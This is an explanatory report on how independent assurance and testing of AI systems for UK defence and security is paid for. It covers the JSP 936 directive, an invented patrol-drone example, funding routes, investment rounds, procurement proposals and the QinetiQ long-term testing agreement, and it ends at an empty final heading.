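# How third-party assurance of AI in defence and security is paid for

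## What third-party AI assurance is and how its providers are paid

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how far an AI system does what it should, lawfully and safely. The company that built the system or the organisation that will use it can do this work, but third-party assurance comes from a firm, laboratory or research body that neither developed the system nor will operate it. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police want outside checks because the seller, who knows the product best, also gains most from a favourable report. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which proposes an assessment framework and tries it on two real systems, favours third parties because they can reduce conflicts of interest, which makes the findings more credible.

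The three verbs in the definition come from the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, gave a fuller definition for security work. A system passes if it does everything its makers say it does and nothing it shouldn't, complies with the values of the organisation deploying it, and suits the particular use. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, adopted this definition and added legal compliance. Because the result depends on the use, nobody can clear an AI system once for every purpose. The term "third-party" can mislead, because Powell and Oswald's "third-party AI" is AI that outside companies help to build, whereas a third-party assurance provider is an outside assessor.

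### A patrol drone, from requirement to re-test

Suppose the UK Ministry of Defence is buying a drone to patrol coastal waters. A small company has written the drone's image classifier, software that labels the vessels in each camera frame as fishing boat, cargo ship, patrol craft or unknown. Operators ashore use the labels to decide where the drone goes next. The case is invented, but the duties in it come from *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), the directive that governs AI across the Ministry of Defence.

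First, someone has to turn a general aim into a requirement that a system could fail in a test. For example, "reliably identifies vessels" might become "finds 95% of vessels over five metres long, by day, from below 600 metres, in waves of up to two metres". Engineers call the conditions in that requirement the operational design domain, meaning the circumstances for which the system is built. At this stage, providers mostly sell consultants' time to draft the requirement, list the hazards and help the project team rate the risk.

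The provider then plans the tests, choosing which conditions to sample and how heavily, and deciding what the classifier should do when it meets something outside its domain, such as an oil rig or a lens covered in spray. A good answer in such cases is "unknown" rather than "patrol craft". JSP 936 requires the tests to cover the edges of the domain and show that the classifier behaves safely beyond them.

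The price of a test plan can jump because stricter requirements need many more sightings. If a classifier finds only 95% of vessels, its chance of finding *n* independent vessels in a row is 0.95 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at *n* = 59. A tester who records 59 independent sightings without a miss can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the classifier finds at least 95% of vessels. Showing that it finds at least 99%, with the same confidence, takes 299 sightings without a miss. Showing this separately for clear days, dusk, rain and haze takes 1,196. Consecutive frames from one video clip do not count as independent sightings.

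The ministry distinguishes training data, from which the model learns, test data, with which the developers check their own progress, and verification data, which a separate team uses to check the result. Teams must keep the three apart and, where possible, collect the verification data separately. A provider can therefore charge for collecting the sightings, which involves hiring boats, flying the camera and labelling the frames. It can also generate synthetic images, but it then has to show that they are a fair substitute, because a model may pick up on features that no human would notice. Supplying the verification data is probably the most expensive step in the drone case. It is also the step where the provider's independence is easiest to see, since the developer has never had the pictures.

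The provider then runs the tests, ideally on the drone's own processor, because the project team must account for any difference between the test set-up and the real one. It may also try to fool the classifier with deliberately misleading images. For this stage it charges for testers' hours, software licences and time in a laboratory or on a range, and delivers a report. Powell and Oswald proposed a standard form for this kind of evidence, the system card, with sections on legal compliance, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics. Ideally, the supplier and customer fill it in together, and the completed card becomes the assurance case, the central file of evidence that the system meets its requirements.

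The ministry decides whether to field the drone. The assessor may brief the officials making that decision and explain how far they can rely on the numbers, but it does not approve anything and has little to bill for at this stage.

Six months later the developer retrains the classifier on winter footage. The new version may perform better in snow but worse in July, a failure that engineers call catastrophic forgetting, so the ministry's rules call for tests of the old behaviour as well as the new. A change of processor or a move to another sea raises similar questions. Providers can sell monitoring by subscription or repeat the tests after each change, but there may be no money for this work by then. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, points out that the ministry has yet to turn its demand for continuing assurance into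 concrete contract terms.

### JSP 936 and the demand it creates

JSP 936 covers nearly every defence project that involves AI, from target recognition to personnel software, but excludes tools such as predictive text and low-risk office software. Each use of AI gets one of five ethical risk ratings: minor, moderate, major, severe or critical. The rating combines the likelihood and impact of harm, and determines who must approve the project. The department's Second Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, a minister approves projects at the top of the scale. Department-wide committees on requirements and investment approve those in the middle, and the service or command running the project approves those rated minor or moderate.

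The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place and working. Good evidence that the safeguards work can therefore support a lower rating and a shorter route to approval, which gives assurance a practical value to the project team. How the software is used matters as much as the software itself. If the drone's labels were used for a weapon instead of a patrol route, the project would be one of the applications for which the ministry requires special attention.

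Assurance under the directive also continues after delivery. Teams must monitor the system's performance and surroundings at an "appropriate rate", re-test it after updates, and take it out of use if it behaves unacceptably. The heads of the main budget areas must give the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. Each area has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that this evidence exists. An AI Practitioner's Handbook gives suppliers templates and checklists that, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, help them set up a repeating assurance process.

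JSP 936 creates a demand for evidence but does not oblige anyone to hire an outside assessor to produce it. The verification team must be separate from the developers, but it can be part of the ministry. Outside support is compulsory only where in-house competence falls short, and even then part of its purpose is to build up the ministry's own staff. The directive sets aside no money and does not specify who pays for the evidence. Budget holders must ensure that the managers they delegate to have adequate resources, though the cover note describes many of the directive's requirements as an "aiming point".

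The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026. No revised version appears to have come out by early December, and CSIS treats the 2024 text as current. Change is still likely. In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) promised a new strategic approach to AI and further work on its legal and ethical framework. It also set out plans to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways of rapidly evaluating any model from any supplier. That could take some work away from outside firms or give them a common method.

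Meanwhile, the amount of military AI that needs checking is growing. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put planned British spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030 and urged the government to invest in mandatory testing as well.

### Who the providers are, and what defence work costs them

The UK government counts third-party firms as a fairly small part of an assurance market worth about £1 billion in 2024. Some are specialist start-ups, which tend to sell testing software and the expertise to use it. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) lists one of them, Advai, among the country's small defence AI companies. Others are large consultancies and engineering firms that sell assurance alongside much else. QinetiQ, a British defence technology company,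 runs testing and evaluation of military equipment at 16 ministry sites, so it already has the ranges and security-cleared staff that a newcomer lacks.

National laboratories offer expertise in measurement and a public reputation. British police went to the National Physical Laboratory for independent tests of live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Non-profit research bodies, such as Britain's Alan Turing Institute, mostly supply methods, training and studies. Some go further, such as MITRE, an American non-profit that works for federal agencies and has an AI assurance laboratory. Buyers cannot easily tell good providers from bad. The UK government found that none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

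Assessing AI for defence is usually harder than assessing civilian AI, where an assessor can often rent computing by the hour and receive the model over the internet. Staff may need security clearance, which the Defence Committee found hard for smaller and non-traditional suppliers to obtain. The firm may also need List X status, the approval that lets a contractor hold secret material on its own premises. These requirements reduce the number of firms that can compete for the work.

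Classified data also raises the cost of assurance. A model trained on secret imagery must be classified at least as highly as the imagery, and combining many pieces of data can raise the level further. If the drone's training footage is secret, the assessor needs secure computers just to open the classifier. The assessor may also struggle to find out what to test. Karner and colleagues report that assurance firms often have little access to training data or to details of the intended operation, and developers outside defence also withhold information on grounds of commercial confidentiality.

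Realistic test environments are the other large expense. An assessor cannot tell from photographs how the classifier will perform with a vibrating camera, salt on the lens or an opponent jamming the data link, so they need a range, aircraft, boats and permission to use them. According to Karner and colleagues, some defence and security organisations themselves lack places to test in realistic enough conditions.

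Much of this expense is fixed. A secure room costs the same whether the firm tests one drone a year or ten, and the firm must pay for it before sending its first invoice. Faster procurement adds to the difficulty. Since April 2026 the ministry has had a three-month fast-track process for buying software and AI. Previously, contracts above £20 million took 6.5 years on average. An assessor still waiting for clearances when the three months begin will probably be too late to take part.

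### The routes by which money arrives

An order for a single test campaign can pay for testing the drone, but it is poorly suited to funding the secure room needed beforehand or the re-testing afterwards. This is one reason providers draw on several sources of income.

The most direct form of payment is a fee from the buyer. The project team purchasing the drone chooses an assessor and pays for a defined piece of work, such as a test plan, a test campaign or a report. Payment ends when the assessor delivers the work, or sooner if the project loses its budget.

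The supplier can pay instead. The classifier's developer then picks the assessor, agrees the scope and buys evidence that will help it win or keep the sale. The developer has less reason to keep paying once the ministry has accepted the system, unless the contract requires it to keep testing.

Officials or expert panels award grants and research contracts by choosing among proposals for new tools and methods, as in the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund that the UK government announced in 2025. The money covers development up to an agreed date or milestone, but seldom covers using the finished tool on actual systems, such as drones.

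A central budget can also fund a shared facility. A department decides what to build and who may use it, and a provider either earns a fee for running the facility or saves the cost of building its own. The funding lasts only as long as the budget line, which may be short for a pilot. For example, the AI Model Arena, where the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre has suppliers' models tested on military tasks, had still not been made permanent when CSIS examined it in 2026.

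In a pooled contract, several public bodies buy together. A lead body selects the assessors and sets the terms on which all members can order tests, advice or monitoring. If the contract is a framework agreement, it guarantees no orders, so the assessors' income stops when the members stop ordering or the agreement expires.

Private investors provide capital when they expect future sales, and that money can cover costs that no customer is paying for yet, such as staff, software and secure premises. They stop investing when those sales look doubtful, and capital may be scarce from the start. One expert told the House of Commons Defence Committee that only a few smaller venture capital funds were investing in British defence AI.

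Philanthropic foundations and individual donors fund work that fits their own aims, and they are more likely to pay for research, open methods or a non-profit's salaries than for a check on a particular military system. Their grants usually run for a fixed term, and a donor can decline to renew a grant or refuse to support military work at all.

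## Where the money falls short

The most direct evidence on how money reaches AI assurance firms in British defence and security comes from a small study by Karner and colleagues. The four researchers work at Imperial College London and CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's centre for security research. Between August and October 2025, they read government guidance and public information about the assurance market and interviewed 15 people from government bodies and the industry. They intended the study as groundwork for a larger plan for the sector.

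### What the interviews found about funding

New providers often begin with a pilot, a small trial contract. A firm that cannot tell whether a pilot will lead to more work has little reason to build a product for defence, and Karner and colleagues list short contracts among the obstacles to supply. They add that a small start-up may be unable to take on projects that carry high risk, offer uncertain returns, or stop it from keeping the intellectual property in the tools it develops. Losing those rights can do lasting damage. A tool for testing image classifiers costs the same to write for one customer as for twenty, but a firm that hands over the rights is paid once for its engineers' time and cannot sell the tool to anyone else.

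Buyers are short of money too. Karner and colleagues describe a growing gap between what defence and security bodies hope to do with AI and the funds they have for assuring it. Some buyers do pay for assurance, as the police tests of facial recognition show, and Karner and colleagues don't say that buyers have no budget for it. But they reported that much of the money for autonomous systems would not reach British defence until 2027. Procurement was also slow. One official told them that anyone who bought models the way the ministry buys tanks would get "one model a decade". These delays make it hard for officials to signal to the industry that orders are coming.

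Third-party assurance providers miss out on some work for reasons that have little to do with budgets. Officials may assume that any system the government buys has already passed an assurance process. Others cannot judge which providers are good, so they adapt an in-house procedure instead. Some like using existing internal processes, which one interviewee called "free resources", although these still take up colleagues' time. Police bodies cannot describe sensitive work to the whole market, so they tend to go back to the same few companies that have already passed vetting.

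Fifteen interviews are enough to discover a common problem, but they give only a rough estimate of how common it is. If one in five people in the field had run into some difficulty, a random sample of 15 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of including at least one of them. But when two people out of 15 raise a point, the 95% confidence interval for its share of the whole field runs from about 2% to about 40%. That interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes a random sample and Karner and colleagues picked their interviewees.

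The funding findings rest on even fewer people. The authors cite one public-sector interviewee on the risks that small firms cannot bear, one government official on slow procurement and weak signals to industry, and nobody on short contracts. The evidence about providers' money troubles therefore comes largely from the customers' side. The study includes no company accounts, typical contract lengths or count of firms that had given up on defence. It describes a plausible mechanism but does not show how many firms are affected or how much money is missing. The interviews also ended before the ministry's three-month fast track opened in April 2026, so the complaint about slow procurement may be partly out of date.

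*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the technology trade association techUK, called the country's evaluation capacity "fragmented and under-resourced" for a ministry with more than 400 AI initiatives under way. The article draws on CETaS research, so its support for the CETaS findings is only partly independent.

### A four-month pilot and an 18-month wait

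An invented example shows why the gap after a pilot matters. An assurance firm has a team that costs £50,000 a month, including premises and software. It wins a £200,000 pilot, which covers the team's costs for four months. The customer likes the result, but the follow-on contract starts 18 months after the pilot began. By then the team has cost £900,000, and the firm has had to find £700,000 of it elsewhere.

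The sum to find is the monthly cost multiplied by the months until the follow-on starts paying, minus the price of the pilot. The firm can try to improve either the price or the wait:

| Case | Price of pilot | Follow-on starts after | Sum the firm must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | £200,000 | 18 months | £700,000 |
| Price up by a quarter | £250,000 | 18 months | £650,000 |
| Price doubled | £400,000 | 18 months | £500,000 |
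| Wait cut by six months | £200,000 | 12 months | £400,000 |
| Wait halved | £200,000 | 9 months | £250,000 |

Each month of waiting costs the firm a quarter of what the pilot earned, so raising the price by 25% gains it as much as having the customer start a month sooner. To close the gap through price alone, the firm would have to charge £900,000 for four months' work that costs it £200,000, and a buyer seems unlikely to agree to that for a trial.

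The wait also determines whether the follow-on contract is worth having. If the new contract pays £75,000 a month for the same team, leaving a monthly surplus of £25,000, the firm needs 28 months to earn back its £700,000. After a nine-month wait it would need ten. The doubt that Karner and colleagues describe makes the recovery longer for investors. If half of all pilots lead nowhere and firms find this out only in month 18, an investor who backs many such firms needs each success to cover one failure as well. Each surviving contract then has to return £1.4 million for the investor to break even, which takes 56 months.

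In practice the firm would not leave its team idle for 14 months. It could dismiss the testers, then recruit and get security clearance for new ones if the contract came. It could also accept a takeover, or hire the team out to banks and software companies. If that work covered half the team's cost after the pilot, the sum the firm had to find would fall to £350,000. But such work is much easier to get if the firm still owns its tools, which is another reason the terms on intellectual property matter.

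The 18-month wait is an assumption, and a real wait could be much shorter. If the follow-on went through a three-month fast track as soon as the pilot ended, it would start after seven months and the firm would need only £150,000. The wait could also be longer, because the firm has to cover the gap until the customer pays, which may be some time after the customer signs.

A pilot backed by the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), the British government's venture fund for security and defence, began to attract attention in December 2026. It is testing software from a company called Conscium that places an AI agent among simulated colleagues and adversaries, asks it questions that its evidence cannot answer, and has a separate model score the replies. Departments could use the software to decide whether an agent is fit to help with tasks such as intelligence briefings. The pilot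 will also examine whether continued monitoring can catch changes after the agent goes into use, work that could provide steady income. *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (Computing & Business, 2026) does not mention the pilot's value or any order to follow it.

### How large the market is

Firms struggle in this market even though the UK government puts its gross value added at £1.01 billion in 2024, counts 524 companies, and forecasts £18.8 billion by 2035. Gross value added is roughly the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in from others, so these amounts are not sales. The 2024 figures come from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with economic analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics.

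Only 84 of the 524 companies DSIT counted specialise in assurance. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that sell assurance along with other things, and 33 companies that adopt AI and assure it in-house. The developers and in-house adopters make up almost half the total, and they are not third parties when they check their own systems. The specialists, mostly very small to medium-sized businesses, account for £360 million of the £1.01 billion. DSIT left out universities, non-profits and research organisations because they do not provide commercial services.

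An official study in 2023 found 17 specialist AI assurance firms. DSIT treats the rise to 84 as evidence of rapid growth. Some of it surely is, but the later figure came from a search designed to find assurance firms, which would probably find more of them than the earlier survey of AI companies in general.

The government's 2025 roadmap also mentions 161 firms but does not reconcile that number with the 524. The larger count probably includes foreign companies that sell in Britain, because the roadmap describes the 524 as companies "operating in the market" and the 161 as "UK-based". This remains a guess, because the roadmap attributes the 161 to the 2024 study, and the main text of that study does not contain the number.

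The forecast of £18.8 billion has a similar problem. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts only £6.53 billion by 2035, or growth of about 18% a year from 2024. It assumes that the market will keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even with many of the present barriers still in place. Reaching £18.8 billion would take about 30% a year. The government gives the higher figure for a market in which barriers to widespread AI adoption have come down, but neither the roadmap nor the main 2024 study contains a calculation for it. A paper from the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, puts the opportunity for Britain at over £18 billion a year, but that estimate is for 2030, five years earlier, and comes from different analysts.

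The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the gross value added of the whole British AI sector at £11.8 billion. If the forecast is right, assurance alone will be more than one and a half times that size in 2035. For assurance to reach the forecast while keeping its present share of roughly 9%, the whole sector would have to grow to about £220 billion. The comparison is rough because the two studies drew their boundaries differently. Computer Weekly pointed out that the sector study counts companies as varied as Fujitsu and the London Stock Exchange Group. The sector did double in a single year, however, so very fast growth is possible for a while.

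None of these figures shows defence separately. DSIT names financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as the specialists' key customers. It also estimates that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than the market's present turnover, but gives no figure for the armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. Providers cannot pay salaries from this potential spending. There appears to be no newer official estimate. In 2026, techUK's *One year on*, a notice for an event about the roadmap, still used the estimates of £1 billion for 2024 and £18.8 billion for 2035.

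### What private investors have backed

Investors fund companies that check AI, but little of the money has visibly gone to checking AI for defence. The clearest case is SAIF Autonomy, a British start-up that had raised $1.2 million (£950,000, according to BusinessCloud) by early April 2025 in a round led by Fusion Fund, a Californian venture firm. The start-up already had contracts with the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre and the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, according to *SAIF Autonomy Raises $1.2M with Fusion Fund*, an announcement from Cambridge Future Tech, which helped to found it. Its main product runs on board a drone or vehicle and intervenes when the AI is about to break a set rule, so the company is more a supplier of safeguards than an independent assessor. A wait like the one in the invented example would use up almost three-quarters of the £950,000.

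A firm with close ties to intelligence agencies does not necessarily sell to them. AI Score, whose advisers include a former director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, raised $5.4 million (£4 million) in a round led by Fuel Ventures. Black Country Radio's *Former NCSC executive raises millions for start-up AI Score* mentions investors from national security, technology and finance. Yet Tech.eu's *UK startup AI Score raises $5.4M* (September 2026) reports that the company plans to spend the money on tools for managing AI agents in businesses.

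The larger rounds went to firms with commercial customers. Mindgard, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, raised $30 million (£22.2 million). Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* names customers in finance, pharmaceuticals, gaming, digital services, semiconductors and healthcare. Aveni, which is launching products to assess AI agents that deal with financial consumers, raised £12 million. Edinburgh Innovations' *Fintech startup Aveni announces £12m raise* (2026) lists Lloyds Banking Group and Nationwide among Aveni's backers, so both have funded assurance for their own industry. Disseqt AI, whose work includes testing an agent for a global sports league, took part in an $8 million round, according to Investegate's *SVV investment in AI governance platform*. Mindgard, Aveni and AI Score together raised about £38 million, some forty times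 SAIF Autonomy's round.

Companies that build defence AI can also raise more than SAIF Autonomy did. Arondite, whose software lets one operator manage several drones and robots, raised $10 million in its seed round, according to Bdaily's *AI defence start-up raises $12 million funding boost* (2025). In the United States, Polygraf AI raised $9.5 million to sell to business, defence and intelligence customers. RegTech Analyst's *Polygraf AI raises $9.5m to expand trusted defence AI* describes small language models for security and transparency, which are a product to install rather than an outside assessment.

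These comparisons are limited because SAIF Autonomy's round was pre-seed, the earliest kind, while Mindgard's was a Series A, which investors normally offer to a company that already has customers. Some firms may also have military customers they cannot name, and some rounds never become public. The announcements are good evidence that investors will pay for AI assurance in general, but weaker evidence of how much of that money reaches defence.

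### Too little capital, or too few orders

The shortage has two possible explanations. Providers may lack capital, so that good firms run out of money before they can prove themselves. Or they may lack committed orders, and investors are reasonably refusing to fund a business without customers. Grants and public investment would address a lack of capital, but only buyers can supply orders.

A firm needs capital up front because it must pay for secure rooms and cleared staff before its first invoice. The UK government says in its roadmap that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak. One reason is positive externalities, or benefits to people who do not pay for them, which Frontier Economics lists among the market's barriers. A firm that works out how to test a classifier's performance in sea spray may help every later naval project, including its rivals', but it collects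 a fee only from its own customer. Investors will therefore put in less than the method is worth to everyone who benefits.

Advai, the British company that tests AI by trying to break it, provides some evidence for this. From 2020 it grew on project money from Dstl and the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a government body that funds new ideas for defence, and only later took on commercial customers. Its chief executive, David Sully, argues in DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better* that companies like his need such support if assurance is to keep up with AI research done in private. He has an interest in saying so, and the account was published by one of Advai's funders. Advai's history also fits the other explanation fairly well, since DASA and Dstl were paying for particular projects they wanted done.

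Mindgard and Aveni support the view that the problem is a lack of orders rather than a lack of willing investors. They raised capital because banks, drug companies and others buy, or look likely to buy, their products. If British investors were unwilling to fund assurance firms, these commercial ones would have struggled too, and DSIT counts high levels of venture capital investment among Britain's strengths in assurance. Karner and colleagues also find that providers are reluctant because they are unsure what will follow a pilot. They expect defence organisations, with their large technology budgets, to have the most influence on demand.

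The invented firm helps to separate the two explanations. If an investor gave it the missing £700,000, it would survive until month 18, but without a contract it would then be back where it started and the investor would have lost the money. If the customer instead placed a binding order at the end of the pilot for work starting in month 18, the firm could try to borrow. At 10% interest a year, drawing £50,000 a month for 14 months would cost it about £40,000, less than one month of the team's wages and rent. The binding order would turn most of the capital problem into a modest financing cost. A real lender might want more than 10% from a small company, especially if the customer kept the right to cancel, but even at a much higher rate the interest would be far less than £700,000.

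For firms that have already completed a successful pilot, the evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that the main shortage is of orders rather than investment. The best test would be whether defence assurance firms with long, binding contracts still fail to raise money, but no published study appears to have examined this.

For newcomers, a lack of capital is a more convincing explanation. A firm without clearances or secure premises may be unable to compete for the order that would pay for them, even if the ministry places many orders. Two other barriers that Frontier Economics lists, information asymmetries and coordination failure, make this worse. Buyers who cannot tell a good assessor from a bad one prefer firms with a record in defence, and firms cannot acquire that record until a buyer hires them without one.

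## The case for making the defence buyer pay

If assurance firms lack orders more than capital, the obvious remedy is for defence and security bodies to order more assurance and pay for it themselves. They have the most to lose from a bad system. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that AI failures could cause deaths and miscarriages of justice, and permanently damage public trust. A buyer that will face those consequences has good reason to pay to find faults before a system goes into service. A supplier has less reason to do so, because it gains from a favourable report.

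The buyer also knows the mission. In the patrol drone example, the ministry knows which waters the drone will watch, what an opponent might do to the data link, and whether it is worse to miss a patrol craft or to raise a false alarm about a fishing boat. An assessor working for the ministry can ask about all this, while one working for the developer has to rely on what the ministry has told the developer.

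Only the buyer, moreover, can turn policy into paid work for assurance firms. JSP 936 does not provide money for outside tests, but if each project had some, these firms could plan for the sales. One official told Karner and colleagues about an arrangement in which government sets the criteria, industry assures its systems against them, and government then validates the result, either itself or through a third party. The buyer would pay for at least the validation.

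### A separate route and a protected budget

Di Cooke, who wrote the CSIS brief on AI procurement, proposes two ways for British defence to pay for assurance. The first is a separate commercial route for assurance-as-a-service, through which the ministry would buy tests, model validation and monitoring directly from accredited outside firms. For a drone's classifier, for example, it would sign one contract with the developer and a separate, independent one with the tester, so the developer would not choose who tests its product.

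Cooke wants the Defence Commercial Function, the ministry's procurement organisation, to set up this route. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC) would specify the work and act as the technical buyer, which makes sense because many project teams struggle to say what assurance they need. The route depends on accredited providers, and hardly any exist yet. Cooke would add a defence layer to the planned civilian certification scheme to help produce them.

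The proposal does not specify whose budget would pay. If DAIC paid from a central budget, project teams would get their tests free and have no reason to skimp, but DAIC would have to ration them. If each project paid, a project manager short of money could ask for a smaller test even if DAIC had specified a thorough one.

Under the second proposal, every AI contract would include money for monitoring, performance evaluation, retraining and updates throughout the system's working life. DAIC would publish a standard clause, and Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's equipment-buying arm, would write it into each contract at the start. The money would be ring-fenced, so nobody could spend it on anything else. CSIS argues that without such funding, monitoring stops being an obligation and depends on goodwill.

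Contracts would also list the events that require a decision on whether to retrain the model, such as falling performance or incident reports from operators, and name the official who decides. This would make an assessor's work easier to predict, since a retrained model usually needs new tests. But a proposed fast route for routine updates would reduce the testing each one needs.

The clause has a weakness for assurance firms, because it puts the monitoring money into a contract with the AI developer. The developer could do the monitoring itself. It could also hire an assessor, but it would then again be choosing its own assessor, this time at the ministry's expense. An independent firm would benefit more if the ministry kept the money separate and spent it through the assurance-as-a-service route. The two proposals therefore work better together, although Cooke presents them as separate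 recommendations.

The effect on a provider's income could be large. The invented firm in the previous section has a team that costs £600,000 a year. If the firm earned £100,000 a year from monitoring and re-testing one system, six systems would cover the team's cost, and any new test campaign would bring in extra income. If one system were cancelled, the firm would lose a sixth of its monitoring and re-testing income instead of all of it.

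A new commercial route offers much less if no money is set aside for it. In 2022 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office, gave 79 companies places on a contract route for AI testing, with awards of up to $15 million. Such a ceiling limits the buyer's spending but does not commit the buyer to spend anything.

### Assurance contracts in 2025 and 2026

The UK Ministry of Defence has awarded at least one contract for AI assurance alone. In December 2025 it awarded five lots of technical support for the Defence AI Centre (DAIC), and Deloitte won the lot for AI assurance. The ministry's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025) values the five lots at £17.5 million in total before VAT. It gives no separate value for the assurance lot, which would be worth £3.5 million if the ministry had split the money equally.

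Even that would be a maximum. The Ministry of Defence's *Pipeline Notice DDAI 006 DAIC AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025) describes two-year contracts with an option for a third year, under which DAIC orders work in stages up to a fixed limit. The assurance lot pays for people to lead DAIC's assurance programme, give it technical advice, and help create processes, tools and risk frameworks for the whole of defence. This is different from testing a particular drone and reporting the result.

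Advai won the data science lot instead. That lot includes developing ways to measure and assure prototypes, so some spending on assurance goes to a specialist but is labelled as data science.

The US Navy came closer to paying for an outside test in February 2026, when it ordered a year of assurance testing for large language models from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory on behalf of the Marine Corps' training command. Govly's *Johns Hopkins Univ Awarded Delivery Order for AI Assurance Testing* puts the order at $500,000 (roughly £370,000), enough to pay for the invented firm's team for about seven months. Govly, a commercial contract tracker, describes the award as competitive. But another database, HigherGov, lists a different order under the same parent contract as sole-source, meaning the Navy considered only one supplier. A start-up probably had no chance to bid for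 the testing order.

No larger assurance-only contract from either defence ministry appears to be public for these two years. Actual spending is probably higher, because a search of public contracts would miss classified orders and tests bought as part of larger programmes, but the contracts that are public are small and short. Advai's work on the AI Model Arena began as a pilot. DSEI Gateway News' *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025) puts the time for developing the platform at about four months.

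### QinetiQ's 25-year agreement

Karner and colleagues list multi-year public–private partnerships as a possible answer to short contracts. In such a partnership, the buyer commits to paying for several years, and the provider keeps people and equipment ready. They mention an existing example, the Long-Term Partnering Agreement between the Ministry of Defence and QinetiQ.

QinetiQ was part of a government research agency until 2001, when the ministry split the agency to prepare for privatisation. The company first ran the ministry's test sites under a short-term contract. In 2003 the two sides replaced that contract with a 25-year agreement, which the defence minister Lewis Moonie (2003) called the option most likely to maximise value for money. A memorandum in the Public Accounts Committee's *Minutes of Evidence* valued the deal at £5.6 billion and noted that QinetiQ had won it without competition.

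The ministry pays QinetiQ in two parts, according to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007). QinetiQ receives a guaranteed income for the fixed costs of maintaining and operating the sites, and customers pay separately for each test. The ministry expected these test fees to bring in another £50 million to £60 million a year. The plan also included £136 million of investment and rationalisation in the first five years, and the contract allowed QinetiQ to recover the depreciation on that investment. The company could therefore modernise a missile range without knowing how many tests customers would buy.

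The original term ends in March 2028, but the ministry has used an option to extend it by five years. The Ministry of Defence's *LTPA Extension* (2024) values those years at £1,533.3 million, or about £307 million a year. That is more than 500 times the annual cost of the invented firm's team. The ministry's May 2025 announcement of the extension, *Major £1.5 billion defence contract with British firm ensures world-class equipment testing*, lists missile firings and test pilot training among the work at the sites. QinetiQ's *LTPA extension worth £1.54 billion to modernise test & evaluation* (2025) reported a £166 million order for current investments in testing.

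Auditors have not established whether the agreement is good value. In 2007 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, could not tell whether QinetiQ had delivered the lower prices and better service that the ministry expected from privatisation. The agreement fixed prices for only the first five years, after which the two sides would renegotiate them every five years. The auditors warned that QinetiQ might secure large price increases if the ministry had no good benchmarks or no other contractor could do the work. QinetiQ could also end the contract from the tenth year if it disagreed with the result of a price review.

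At the Public Accounts Committee, an MP later asked Bill Jeffrey, a senior ministry official, whether he had evidence for the ministry's view that it was getting value for money. Jeffrey replied that he had no detailed material in front of him and ought to write to the committee. The committee's *Twenty-Fourth Report*, published in 2008, concluded that the ministry would need robust benchmarks.

These findings are almost twenty years old, and no later audit of the agreement itself seems to be public. The National Audit Office's *Improving value for money in non-competitive procurement of defence equipment* (2017) accepts that a long relationship with one supplier can sometimes be the best value, but that point is about defence buying in general. The extension could mean that the ministry is satisfied with QinetiQ, but it could also mean that no replacement was ready, since the official notice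 says the extra years will allow an orderly move to a successor arrangement.

### Would it suit a software tester?

QinetiQ's agreement covers assets that last for decades and few companies could duplicate. But a software tester relies on skilled people, testing tools and secure computers, and its methods may date quickly. CSIS warns that AI capability changes within the lifespan of any single vendor relationship. A 25-year contract for testing image classifiers would therefore be hard to justify in 2026.

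The two-part payment would transfer much better. Suppose the ministry guaranteed the invented firm £30,000 a month to keep a cleared team and a secure room ready, and paid separately for each test. Over the 14 months between the pilot and the follow-on contract, the firm would receive £420,000 even if nobody ordered a test, so it would have to find £280,000 instead of £700,000. In return, the ministry would have cleared assessors ready for fast-track purchases. The ministry would risk spending £360,000 a year on a team with too little to do.

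The danger of depending on one supplier should also be smaller than it is with missile ranges. Building a second range is very expensive, but the ministry could hire two or three software testing firms and compare their prices and results. To switch between them, it would need to own the test data and records, so that a new firm could repeat the old firm's tests.

Software testers might instead get work under the arrangement that replaces QinetiQ's. Defence Equipment and Support's *Defence Test and Evaluation Service Future (DTES)(F)* (2026) divides future services into virtual, live and deployable testing. The virtual part, which covers modelling and simulation, is closest to what these firms sell. But the contract is not due to start until April 2033, far too late for a firm trying to survive the months after a pilot.

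### Time pressure, low prices and closed doors

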